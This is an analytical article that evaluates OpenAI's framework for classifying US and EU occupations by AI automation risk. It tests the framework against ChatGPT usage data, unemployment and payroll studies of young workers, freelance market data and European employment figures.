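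The real figures are close to that. If the high-risk group's exposed work were realized at the less-change group's rate, its realized exposure would be 21.0% instead of 23.8%. So only 2.8 of the 17.4 percentage points between the two groups come from heavier use of ChatGPT for exposed tasks. For the same amount of exposed work, the published averages differ by only about 13%, although Richmond writes that the threefold difference holds "even when AI can perform similar tasks in less affected jobs".

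The overhang has a similar problem. It is largest in the high-risk group, as Richmond stresses, but with 90% exposure that group also has the most room for a gap. The unrealized share of exposed work is slightly larger in the reorganizing group (78%) than in the high-risk group (74%). Some of what looks like slow adoption may also be work that AI can't yet speed up much, since the 2023 labels probably rate too many tasks as exposed.

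### Does the need for a person slow adoption?

The groups with high exposure offer a better test. Richmond argues that the uneven overhang shows that technical capability, human necessity, demand and institutional friction all limit adoption. If the need for a person slows adoption, a smaller share of exposed work should be realized in the reorganizing group than in the high-risk group. The shares are 22% and 26% respectively, which is consistent with this prediction.

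This only weakly supports the human necessity ratings. Richmond gives no margins of error, and the data leave out company accounts, which lawyers and accountants may be especially likely to use because they handle confidential documents. Richmond also names law and education among the fields where use is growing, although lawyers and teachers are two of OpenAI's examples of workers who remain necessary.

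The growth group has the highest rate, at 31%. This is consistent with the framework, which separates growing from shrinking occupations by demand, not use. Heavy ChatGPT use is therefore a poor warning sign of falling employment on its own. A tutor and a data-entry clerk could both use it every day, and Richmond would still expect employment to rise for tutors and fall for data-entry clerks.

Consumer chats could also miss automation. If a company replaced its call center with an AI system connected directly to its phone lines, no customer service representative would open ChatGPT for help. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a broader move from short chats to agents, which can work on a task for minutes or hours without supervision. Richmond's data come from early in that change. Even inside OpenAI, ChatGPT remained the default AI tool for work for the first few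 months after the company publicly released Codex, its coding agent.

As people move to agents, realized exposure could fall even in jobs where AI does more of the work. The public data may already show this. Rijo reports that computer tasks have fallen to 6.7% of US work requests, while requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. One plausible reason for the fall is that programmers now use Codex for coding, and the data exclude Codex. If so, the data would show software developers using AI less when they had in fact come to rely on it more.

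Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the share of consumer requests concerning work has also fallen, from 51.6% to 32.2%. People may have found more personal uses for ChatGPT or moved their work to company accounts. Realized exposure wouldn't reflect the fall in either case, because it depends only on the mix of tasks within work requests.

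### Nobody knows who is typing

Richmond matches each ChatGPT conversation to a task and credits it to the occupations that list that task, without observing or inferring the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling in a letter, the closest O\*NET task may belong to proofreaders or secretaries. If enough lawyers, managers and teachers do this, clerical occupations could look like heavy users of AI even if no clerk used ChatGPT. The high-risk group includes many clerical occupations, so this error may well raise the group's score.

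Later research by OpenAI suggests that such mismatches are common. For the July study, Chin and Richmond took more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual accounts of US users who had given their department or role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. The users worked in customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, law, marketing and sales. A model matched each message to a detailed work activity, and Chin and Richmond checked whether O\*NET associates that activity with the sender's field.

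They classed 61.5% of the messages as generic, such as those about writing emails or scheduling meetings. Another 21.8% concerned the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned someone else's. Excluding the generic messages, 43.5% (16.8/38.6) were about another occupation's tasks. Among people in customer experience, who often asked for help with marketing or engineering, the share was 77%.

The reverse also happens. Of the marketers' messages that matched customer service work, 70.8% were about discussing goods and services with customers, an activity that O\*NET associates with customer service. Richmond's method would credit such messages to customer service occupations, even though marketers sent them.

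The 43.5% depends on where Chin and Richmond draw the boundaries between occupations. They count an activity as part of someone's occupation if O\*NET links it to that occupation directly, or if its description has a similarity score of at least 0.80 with that of a linked activity. A lower threshold would reduce the crossover. They also exclude messages about occupations outside the eight fields, such as health care, and including those would increase the crossover. The sample covers only office work at organizations that use ChatGPT Business, so it can't show how often nurses or electricians cross such boundaries.

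A message about another occupation's task doesn't necessarily mean that someone has taken on new work. A designer who asks ChatGPT for help with the text for a flyer counts as crossing into marketing, even if they have always written that text. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they don't know what people would have done without AI, or whether anyone used the output. Chatterji was more confident in an interview for Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), saying that the boundaries between jobs are "likely already becoming more flexible".

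The data slightly support Chatterji's view. Among people who send a typical number of messages, crossover is 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred. People in small firms may turn to ChatGPT because they have no specialist to ask. But the difference is small, and the heaviest users show no consistent pattern.

OpenAI's September follow-up looked at what happens after someone first tries a task from another occupation. Some of these tasks became a regular part of how people used AI, and some activities persisted more than others. OpenAI suggests that jobs could broaden without a change in title if these tasks become regular duties.

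Crossover also partly supports Richmond's method. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven non-finance fields. If salespeople start doing their own calculations with AI, a company may need fewer finance clerks, even if the clerks never use AI themselves. Counting requests from everyone can therefore help in judging whether AI is taking over an occupation's tasks. But the result shows how much people use ChatGPT for the kinds of tasks found in high-risk jobs, not how much the people in those jobs use it.

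### Asking workers directly

A survey avoids the problem of matching anonymous chats to jobs by asking people what they do for a living. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a nationally representative US survey to measure the use of generative AI by detailed occupation and task. They found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in use. This supports Richmond's argument that exposure alone is too blunt.

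The findings of Bick and colleagues are less encouraging for the ChatGPT check. They found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. A request that a nurse would describe as planning a patient's care might be classified as "making decisions". Survey respondents may misremember or misreport their use, but the survey at least links their answers to the right job.

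Bick and colleagues also found that people use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Two bookkeepers with nearly identical duties may therefore differ in whether they use AI, and a single score for bookkeepers does not show this difference.

### What outsiders can test

The best public source for checking Richmond's result is the OpenAI Signals data on work activities from October 2026. OpenAI invites researchers to track changes over time and match the figures to other economic data. Researchers can combine the Signals data with O\*NET's task lists and US employment figures to build a rough version of realized exposure, but they can't reproduce Richmond's scores this way.

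A useful test would compare occupations with similar exposure but different levels of human necessity, such as proofreaders and accountants. Researchers could check whether people use ChatGPT less than expected for activities typical of accountants and more than expected for those typical of proofreaders. With exposure about the same, a clear difference would suggest that human necessity affects use. The activities are broad, however, so researchers would have to leave out those that both occupations share.

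A second test would follow the same activities over time, since the OpenAI data now run from July 2024 to September 2026. If the overhang mostly reflects slow adoption, use should gradually spread to exposed activities that people seldom used ChatGPT for in 2025. If the same few activities still dominate after several years, the 2023 labels may have overstated exposure, or people may have moved the other exposed work to other tools. The survey could help distinguish these two explanations, because workers can report using AI whether it came from a chat, an agent or a company system.

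Small changes in the data will be hard to interpret. OpenAI's guide to the first version describes a worldwide sample of 100,000 messages a month, with random noise added to protect privacy. A model also estimates whether each message is "likely part of work". An uncommon activity in one country could appear to rise or fall by chance, so researchers should probably average over several months.

OpenAI could run a much better test. It knows the stated roles of many ChatGPT Business users, and *How enterprises put AI to work* introduces a working paper on how adoption differs by company, role and seniority. With such data, OpenAI could compare messages from people known to hold high-risk and reorganizing jobs at the same level of exposure. It could also report each group's total AI use, which realized exposure does not measure.

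## Checking the groups against unemployment and hiring

Workers can use ChatGPT heavily without anyone losing their job, so Richmond also compares unemployment across the four groups. The figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate.

| Group | First quarter 2024 | First quarter 2026 | Change (points) | Change relative to 2024 |
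|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 | +9% |
| Will reorganize | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 | +10% |
| Grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 | +9% |
| Less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 | +13% |

*The rates and the changes in points are from Richmond.*

Unemployment rose most in the jobs that Richmond expects AI to change least. Those jobs also had the highest unemployment rate to begin with, and as a proportion of that rate, their increase isn't so far from the increases in the other groups. Richmond concludes only that it is still difficult to link AI to the labor market as a whole.

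The equal increases in the three exposed groups are a bigger problem for the framework. If cheaper services were already creating work in the growth group, unemployment there should have risen less than in the high-risk group. Richmond rounds the rates to one decimal place, so the true increases could differ by up to 0.2 points, but nothing in the table supports sorting exposed jobs by demand or by the need for a person.

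The comparison also starts late. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the 2024 figures already include any effect from the first year.

### Whom the unemployment rate misses

Richmond assigns employed people to a group by their current occupation and unemployed people by their most recent one. A group's unemployment rate is the share of its members who are unemployed. This rate captures layoffs well but is bad at capturing jobs that employers never fill.

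Suppose there are 1,000 employed bookkeepers and 35 unemployed ones, an unemployment rate of 3.4%. If employers lay off 50 bookkeepers and all of them look for work, the rate rises to 8.2%. If 50 bookkeepers retire instead and employers don't replace them, the rate rises only to 3.6%, even though the occupation has lost 50 jobs in both cases.

Some of the 50 people who would have replaced the retirees may never have had a job. Without a most recent occupation, they don't belong to any of the four groups. Others may have waited tables in college, and if they are now unemployed, the method counts them under food service. Slow hiring in exposed office jobs could therefore raise unemployment in the group with less immediate change. It would take roughly 200,000 such people to explain that group's extra 0.3 points, so this probably doesn't fully explain them, but it biases the comparison against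 the framework.

People who stop looking for work or go back to school don't count as unemployed. A data-entry clerk who loses that job and finds one in a warehouse counts as an employed warehouse worker, even if the new job pays much less. OpenAI acknowledges in its web article that AI's effects may show up in hiring, entry-level openings or wages before they show up in layoffs.

### No clear rise among exposed workers

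Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a stronger test in March 2026. They also used the CPS, but they tracked unemployment from 2016, long before ChatGPT was released. They compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% whose tasks hardly appeared in the Claude data. Their measure of exposure was based partly on Claude use.

The method, difference-in-differences, tracks the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates. A recession that raises both rates equally leaves the gap unchanged, while a problem specific to exposed jobs widens it. The gap has widened slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the change is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

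The Anthropic researchers estimate that they could detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. They would notice a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled unemployment in exposed jobs from 3% to 6%, but they could miss a smaller rise that still affected many people. In OpenAI's high-risk group, with about 27 million jobs, 1 point would be roughly 280,000 people.

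In the long history, unemployment rose much more when the pandemic began in the less exposed jobs, many of which require people to work in person. That recession was unusual, but it shows that events unrelated to AI can affect unemployment in the groups very differently. OpenAI's table does not include an earlier period that would reveal such differences.

The Budget Lab at Yale looks at the mix of occupations instead. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable jobs should shrink. In an article for Brookings, the Yale researchers reported that the mix had been broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes a June 2026 update, which still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix has changed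 at about the same pace as when computers and the internet spread, though slightly faster in the first months.

Workers' own reports also suggest limited losses. In a poll of 1,250 employed adults cited in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), about 3% said they had been affected by job loss, 6% had moved into roles created by AI, and 9% had received promotions linked to it. However, the poll left out anyone who had lost a job and not found another.

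### Fewer openings for young workers

The best evidence of an effect concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five levels of AI exposure using the labels GPT-4 gave to work tasks in 2023, counting tasks that need extra software as half exposed.

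Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed levels and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other levels (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed level, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

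This fits with the stable totals in the Yale data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and just over half of them were in the exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall among those in exposed jobs amounts to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. A loss that small could be a serious problem for new graduates and still hardly affect a national average.

On the simpler measure above, the shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19% now. This is less growth than the headlines suggest, because the 13% decline that made the paper's first version, from August 2025, well known came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

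Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline is at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has changed little by comparison, but it excludes bonuses, commissions and overtime, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

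Three other analyses also point to hiring:

- The Anthropic researchers counted how many 22-to-25-year-olds started a new job each month. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level. This is barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such fall. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.
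- The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce. Layoffs and slow job searches by the unemployed contributed less. OpenAI's unemployment table can hardly detect this kind of change.
- Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses official records that link employers to their employees. In the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of reduced hiring. It remained stable in less exposed industries.

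Tucker's result is useful because it doesn't depend on which firms use ADP. But Tucker measures exposure by industry rather than occupation, so a young receptionist at a software company counts as exposed. The hiring rate had also largely recovered by early 2025. Tucker attributes the recovery to the smaller number of young employees, which raises the rate even if the number of hires stays the same.

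### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptions, not as estimates of AI's effects. Jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in many ways, and several of these differences could have hurt young workers at about the same time.

Education is the most serious complication. Before any adjustments, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points after the researchers accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. It was 8 points when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

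It's unclear which figure is better. If the pandemic disrupted students' education and made new graduates less attractive to employers, the adjustment rightly removes that effect. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also find a gap among occupations with few college graduates, which a decline in the quality of graduates wouldn't easily explain.

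Critics also point out that exposed jobs were already declining relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs early in the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall may be a return to normal. The remaining 17 are harder to explain that way, especially since the decline continued for more than three years after the earlier gain had disappeared.

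Higher interest rates seem to explain little. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the ADP result almost unchanged. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment decline through mid-2025, but not for the sudden fall in hiring.

The evidence on remote work is mixed. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found a link to AI. The results probably differ because the teams used different data or defined junior workers differently.

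The size of the gap is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The August summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. It also reports that estimates that adjust for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

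In Tucker's data, hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganized their work around it. Some may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, but the speed of the drop makes other causes more plausible for at least the first part of the decline. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* similarly concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates.

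The best argument for a real effect of AI is that the gap depends on how people use it, a pattern that interest rates or remote work wouldn't naturally produce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps someone do it. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment was about 10% lower where automated use was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher. Assistive use had no clear link to employment in that age group and a small positive link among workers over 40.

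The data through mid-2026 rule out mass displacement, but employers have probably become less willing to hire young people for exposed jobs. AI has likely contributed to that, though the 19% probably overstates its effect nationwide. Studies that find no effect mostly look at groups in which young entrants are a small minority, or at people who already have jobs. For example, a Danish survey of 25,000 workers, described in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, found no effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours.

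OpenAI was right in April that unemployment showed no clear sign of AI, and later data don't contradict that. But the signs of trouble have since grown stronger where OpenAI's table couldn't detect them.

### Freelance work

Freelance markets may react sooner than payrolls, because a client who no longer needs help doesn't post a job. A freelancer who loses half their work still counts as employed in the Current Population Survey (CPS).

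SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a June 2026 working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while price became more predictive. Clients may have decided that a cheaper freelancer with AI was good enough.

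Newcomers again seem to do worst. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects. Upwork's managers said AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In 2025, postings had fallen in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Such a broad decline may also reflect a weak market or clients moving to other platforms, so the steeper fall in entry-level projects is better evidence of AI's effect than the totals.

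OpenAI's own study with Upwork is more optimistic. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond report that demand is shifting, clients combine tasks in new ways, and AI-related projects are larger. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main numbers through April 2026. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for other postings in the same line of work and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

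AI-related projects therefore seem to be bigger rather than better paid. The comparison also can't show that AI created the extra work, since clients with large, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills. Testing the framework's growth group would require data on whether total paid work in an occupation rose after AI made that work cheaper.

### A fair test of the four groups

Lists of vulnerable jobs have been wrong before. The Anthropic researchers cite a well-known estimate that companies could move about a quarter of US jobs abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

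None of the studies above tests OpenAI's four groups directly. Most compare high exposure with low exposure, so they put proofreaders, lawyers and tutors in the same category. The finding on automated use supports Richmond's argument that exposure alone is too blunt a measure, but a job where people often hand whole tasks to Claude may still need a person and doesn't necessarily have weak demand.

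| Group | Would support the framework | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | Employment falls as firms adopt AI, perhaps through hiring first | Employment keeps pace with the growth group despite wide adoption |
| Will reorganize | Fewer people work in these jobs, but they keep the central tasks | AI takes over the central tasks as well |
| Grow with AI | Prices fall, and both output and employment rise | Output rises but employment falls |
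| Less immediate change | Employment follows the wider economy | AI causes large losses here first |

The most informative test would compare the growth group with the other exposed jobs, because a theory based on exposure alone predicts similar results for occupations with similar scores. Researchers would have to match occupations by exposure and education and check that their employment had moved together before 2022. They should also report results for young workers separately, since a fall in hiring takes years to affect total employment.

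Even if the framework is right, testing it against employment data may show no clear result until AI's effects are larger. For a 10% productivity gain, most of the employment effects in Richmond's scatter plot lie between about −4% and +4%. The ADP estimates for the most exposed workers over 25 have standard errors of about 3 points, so researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

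OpenAI could make the test possible by publishing each occupation's group as of April 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already have monthly payroll data by occupation and age, and could add the groups to their analysis. Data from after April would then provide a real test, because nobody could have adjusted the groups to fit it.

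## Applying the method to the European Union

European statistics classify jobs differently from US statistics, so Richmond couldn't apply the US groups directly to European workers. The EU's detailed list of occupations is ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations). Each ESCO occupation belongs to a group in ISCO-08, the international classification that statistical offices use to count workers. A two-digit ISCO-08 code stands for a broad group, such as teaching professionals, and a four-digit code for a narrower one, such as secondary school teachers.

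Richmond reused the US exposure scores but made new estimates of human necessity, demand and employment effects for Europe. This division is sensible. For example, a language model can draft much the same contract in France as in the United States, but the rules on who has to sign it may differ.

### Linking ESCO to O\*NET

An official crosswalk connects 2,609 ESCO occupations with 940 from O\*NET through 4,210 links. Richmond gives closer matches more weight:

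| Type of match | Links | Share of links | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 498 | 12% | 1.00 |
| Narrow | 227 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Close | 1,432 | 34% | 0.80 |
| Broad | 2,053 | 49% | 0.70 |

Suppose an ESCO occupation has an exact link to a US occupation with 60% exposure and a broad link to one with 38%. If Richmond takes a weighted average, as seems likely, the result is

(1.00 × 60 + 0.70 × 38) / (1.00 + 0.70) ≈ 50.9%.

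With equal weights it would be 49%, which is below the European cutoff of 50%.

The weights probably make no difference to exposure for most occupations. The median ESCO occupation has only one link, and the average of one score is that score, so a single broad link gives the same exposure as an exact match would. Since almost half of the links are broad, many European scores describe a somewhat different American job. Any errors in the 2023 task labels also carry over to the European scores.

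For 136 ESCO occupations, or 5%, none of the linked O\*NET occupations has an exposure score. Richmond leaves these occupations unclassified. Their workers still count in the totals because the method divides everyone in a broad ISCO group according to the mix of its classified occupations. This in effect assumes that workers in unclassified occupations resemble the rest of their ISCO group.

### New estimates of necessity and demand

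Richmond classified European occupations by human necessity using the same categories and order of priority as in the United States, but with ESCO's descriptions and information about European institutions. For example, lawyers, linguists, and customs officers count as regulatory because someone has to answer for legal interpretation in several languages or for decisions at a border. Of the 2,609 occupations, 49% are physical, 28% are regulatory or accountability-based, and 9% are relational. The remaining 14% don't need a person for any of these reasons.

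These are percentages of job titles, so an occupation with a few hundred workers counts as much as nursing. The share of European employment with higher automation potential is also 14%, but this is a coincidence. Travel agents, for instance, are in the growth group even though their work has no such need for a person.

Richmond estimates a median demand elasticity of about 0.7. If wages were the entire cost, a 10% lower price would raise demand by about 7%, leaving work for about 96.3% of the original workers (0.90 × 1.07). Richmond expects little extra demand for work tied to the number of births or shipments, and much more for optional or project-based services, such as advice on renewable energy.

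Richmond places customer service representatives under greater automation pressure, even though their elasticity is about 1. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the break-even elasticity is above 1 when the price covers more than wages.

Richmond did not blend the European elasticities with the US ones or adjust them to produce particular group sizes. This makes the European estimates more independent, but they still come from an adapted version of the US prompt. If the language model tends to underestimate how much people respond to prices, it probably does so for both the US and Europe. Richmond gives version numbers for the estimation procedures but doesn't name the language model used.

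### Spreading workers over detailed occupations

To calculate shares of employment, Richmond needed to know how many people work in each occupation. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, supplied 2025 figures for each country, but only for about 40 broad two-digit groups. Richmond used US employment data to estimate the numbers for the occupations within each group.

In an invented example, 170,000 Americans work in an O\*NET occupation with an exact link to ESCO occupation A and a broad link to B. The method splits them in the ratio 1.0 to 0.7, assigning 100,000 to A and 70,000 to B. Another 30,000 Americans work in an occupation linked only to C. If A, B and C make up one broad ISCO group, their shares of it are 50%, 35% and 15%. In a country with a million workers in this group, the method puts 500,000 in A, 350,000 in B and 150,000 in C.

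The AI Jobs Transition Framework uses the same shares for every member state. Italy and Estonia can have different numbers of office clerks, but the framework gives both the American mix of clerks within that group. The split between occupations A and B is also odd, because it is based on how well job descriptions match, which doesn't show how many people do each job.

Richmond tested this step with data from Finland, where the statistical office publishes employment for the narrower four-digit groups. Replacing the modeled mix with the real one changed the share of employment in each of OpenAI's four groups by at most 0.85 percentage points. This is reassuring because the differences between countries are often much larger. But the test covers only one country, and US employment still determined the mix within each four-digit group. It also doesn't check whether OpenAI's framework puts occupations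 in the right groups.

### Results for the EU and its members

In the EU, 14% of employment has higher automation potential, 27% will reorganize, 12% may grow with AI and 47% faces less immediate change. The table compares these shares with those for the US and eight member states.

| | Higher automation potential | Will reorganize | Grow with AI | Less immediate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | 14% | 27% | 12% | 47% |
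| **United States** | 18% | 24% | 12% | 46% |
| Germany | 17% | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Greece | 17% | 23% | 13% | 47% |
| Italy | 16% | 24% | 10% | 51% |
| Luxembourg | 13% | 41% | 22% | 25% |
| Netherlands | 13% | 32% | 16% | 40% |
| Sweden | 10% | 33% | 16% | 41% |
| Romania | 10% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| Latvia | 9% | 30% | 13% | 48% |

*Shares of employment, from Richmond. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.*

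The first column is a poor ranking on its own. Sweden and Romania both have 10% of employment in jobs with higher automation potential, but adding the jobs that will reorganize brings the total to 43% in Sweden and only 30% in Romania, where farming and manual work probably account for much of the remaining employment. In Luxembourg, which has many office and finance jobs, the total is 54%.

### Is Europe really different from the United States?

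The EU and US shares in each group differ by at most 4 percentage points. The two groups in which the method points toward less demand for labor add up to 41% in the EU and 42% in the United States. The main difference is how the method divides those jobs between higher automation potential and reorganization. These results hardly support Szczepanski's claim in *OpenAI*, an article for the French news site Electron Libre, that Europe should expect a "significantly different transition" from America's.

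Richmond attributes the difference to Europe's mix of occupations. A larger share of Europeans work in manufacturing, skilled trades, transport, care, education and public services, while a larger share of Americans work in management, sales and business services that firms can deliver online. This explanation only partly fits the numbers. More jobs in manufacturing and trades should make the group with less immediate change larger in Europe, but it is only 1 point larger. Fewer jobs in sales and online services should make the growth group smaller, but it is the same size in both places. More teachers and public officials could enlarge the reorganizing group, so the mix may explain some of the difference.

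Changes in the method could explain some of it too. One change is the exposure cutoff, which is 50% in Europe instead of roughly 15 hours a week. Richmond gives two reasons for the change: Europe has less complete data on task time, and 15 hours is a larger share of a shorter week (43% of a 35-hour week, for example). Because Richmond chose 50% to preserve the US split, the close match between 46% and 47% partly results from that choice and is weak evidence that the two labor markets are alike.

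Another possible change affects the two groups that differ, reorganizing and higher automation potential. In Europe, an exposed occupation with no strong need for a person still counts as reorganizing if its expected employment decline is no more than 0.5%. In the earlier worked example, the direct effect was −5.5%. If extra demand adds back 5.2 percentage points, the net effect is −0.3% and the occupation counts as reorganizing. If demand adds back only 4.9 points, the net effect is −0.6% and the occupation counts as having higher automation potential.

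In the US report, Richmond doesn't state this exception and puts ambiguous cases at high automation risk. If the US version really lacks the exception, the difference in definitions makes Europe look less at risk. As a rough guess, suppose the net effects for exposed European jobs that don't need a person are spread evenly between −4% and 0%. One-eighth of these jobs would then qualify for the exception, and the 14% would be the other seven-eighths. The exception would therefore move about 2% of EU employment out of the high-risk group, which is half the difference between 18% and 14%. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and the exception would explain none of the difference if Richmond also applied it in the United States without mentioning it.

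The rule also oddly excludes a net effect of exactly zero, though it covers declines of up to 0.5%. Taken literally, it classes an occupation expected to lose 0.3% of its jobs as reorganizing, but one expected to lose none as having higher automation potential. Richmond mentions the exception only next to the European scatter plot, not in the appendix on classification, so this may just be careless wording.

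The new ratings of human necessity could shift the results in the same direction. Richmond notes that the ESCO description of a literature teacher shows the human duties more clearly than a task list focused on producing content. If this is true of many occupations, the language model may have rated a person as necessary more often in Europe because it was given different descriptions, not because the work differs.

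The two sets of totals don't cover the same kinds of workers either. Unlike the US payroll figures, Eurostat's include the self-employed and farmers.

OpenAI has already mapped the US classifications onto ESCO for comparison, so it could separate these explanations fairly easily by applying those classifications to European employment. Any change from the US shares would then come from the mix of jobs and the people counted, and the rest of the difference between the US and European results would come from the new ratings and rules. Until someone does this, the 4-point gap is not good evidence that Europe faces less automation.

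### What the country figures can't show

Each ESCO occupation has one classification for all 27 member states. If Greek law required a licensed person to do an occupation's work and Swedish law didn't, the occupation would still be in the same group in both. Two countries with the same share of workers in each broad ISCO group would get identical results, however different their laws, unions or public services. Richmond acknowledges that the figures reflect only the composition of employment.

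Giving each occupation a single rating for all of Europe fits poorly with the European report's central message that institutions determine much of what AI does to jobs. Institutions influence that rating, but because it is the same in every country, they can't explain why Germany has 17% of employment in the higher-automation group and Sweden 10%. Licensing rules in particular vary between member states, so one rating has to be wrong for some of them.

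The figures are also easy to misread. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro in Europa* (2026) relays an Italian headline that 16% of Italy's occupations risk automation, but the figure is a share of workers. The share of occupations in each group is the same in every member state, because the same classifications apply throughout. 观察者网's *OPenAI首席经济学家：欧洲就业问题没有“一刀切”答案* (2026), an article on Chatterji's appearance in Brussels, cites unnamed experts who think Germany should focus on production lines and industrial robots. But the exposure scores concern language models, so Germany's high figure more likely comes from office work.

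### AI use and hiring in Europe

Richmond compared the US groups with ChatGPT use. The European report does not repeat this check, although OpenAI had some of the data. *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (OpenAI, 2026) announced new figures on AI use in the EU in January, five months before the European report. The best evidence on how quickly Europeans are adopting AI therefore comes from surveys, none of which uses OpenAI's groups.

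For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. In January and February 2026, 43% of the Americans used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of the Europeans. European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using AI, about twice the share in Sweden and more than three times the share in Germany.

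Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics account for 55% of the average gap in AI use between the United States and the European countries. With employer encouragement to use AI included, these factors account for nearly all of the gap. Among workers with neither AI training nor tools from their employer, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who weren't. The survey can't prove that encouragement causes use, since employers may encourage it where AI is most helpful. Still, OpenAI's country figures vary only with each country's mix of occupations, which seems to be a limited guide to how fast AI will spread there.

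Adoption by firms makes the contrast sharper. Across the EU, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in early 2025, up from 8% in 2021. The rate was above 35% in Sweden and 26% in Germany, but below 10% in Greece and Romania. Jobs with higher automation potential make up 17% of employment in both Greece and Germany, yet German firms were more than twice as likely to use AI. Sweden's share is only 10%, but because so many of its firms already use AI, any effect on jobs could easily appear there before it does in Greece. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lag behind large ones in every country studied, so a country's typical firm size may matter as well.

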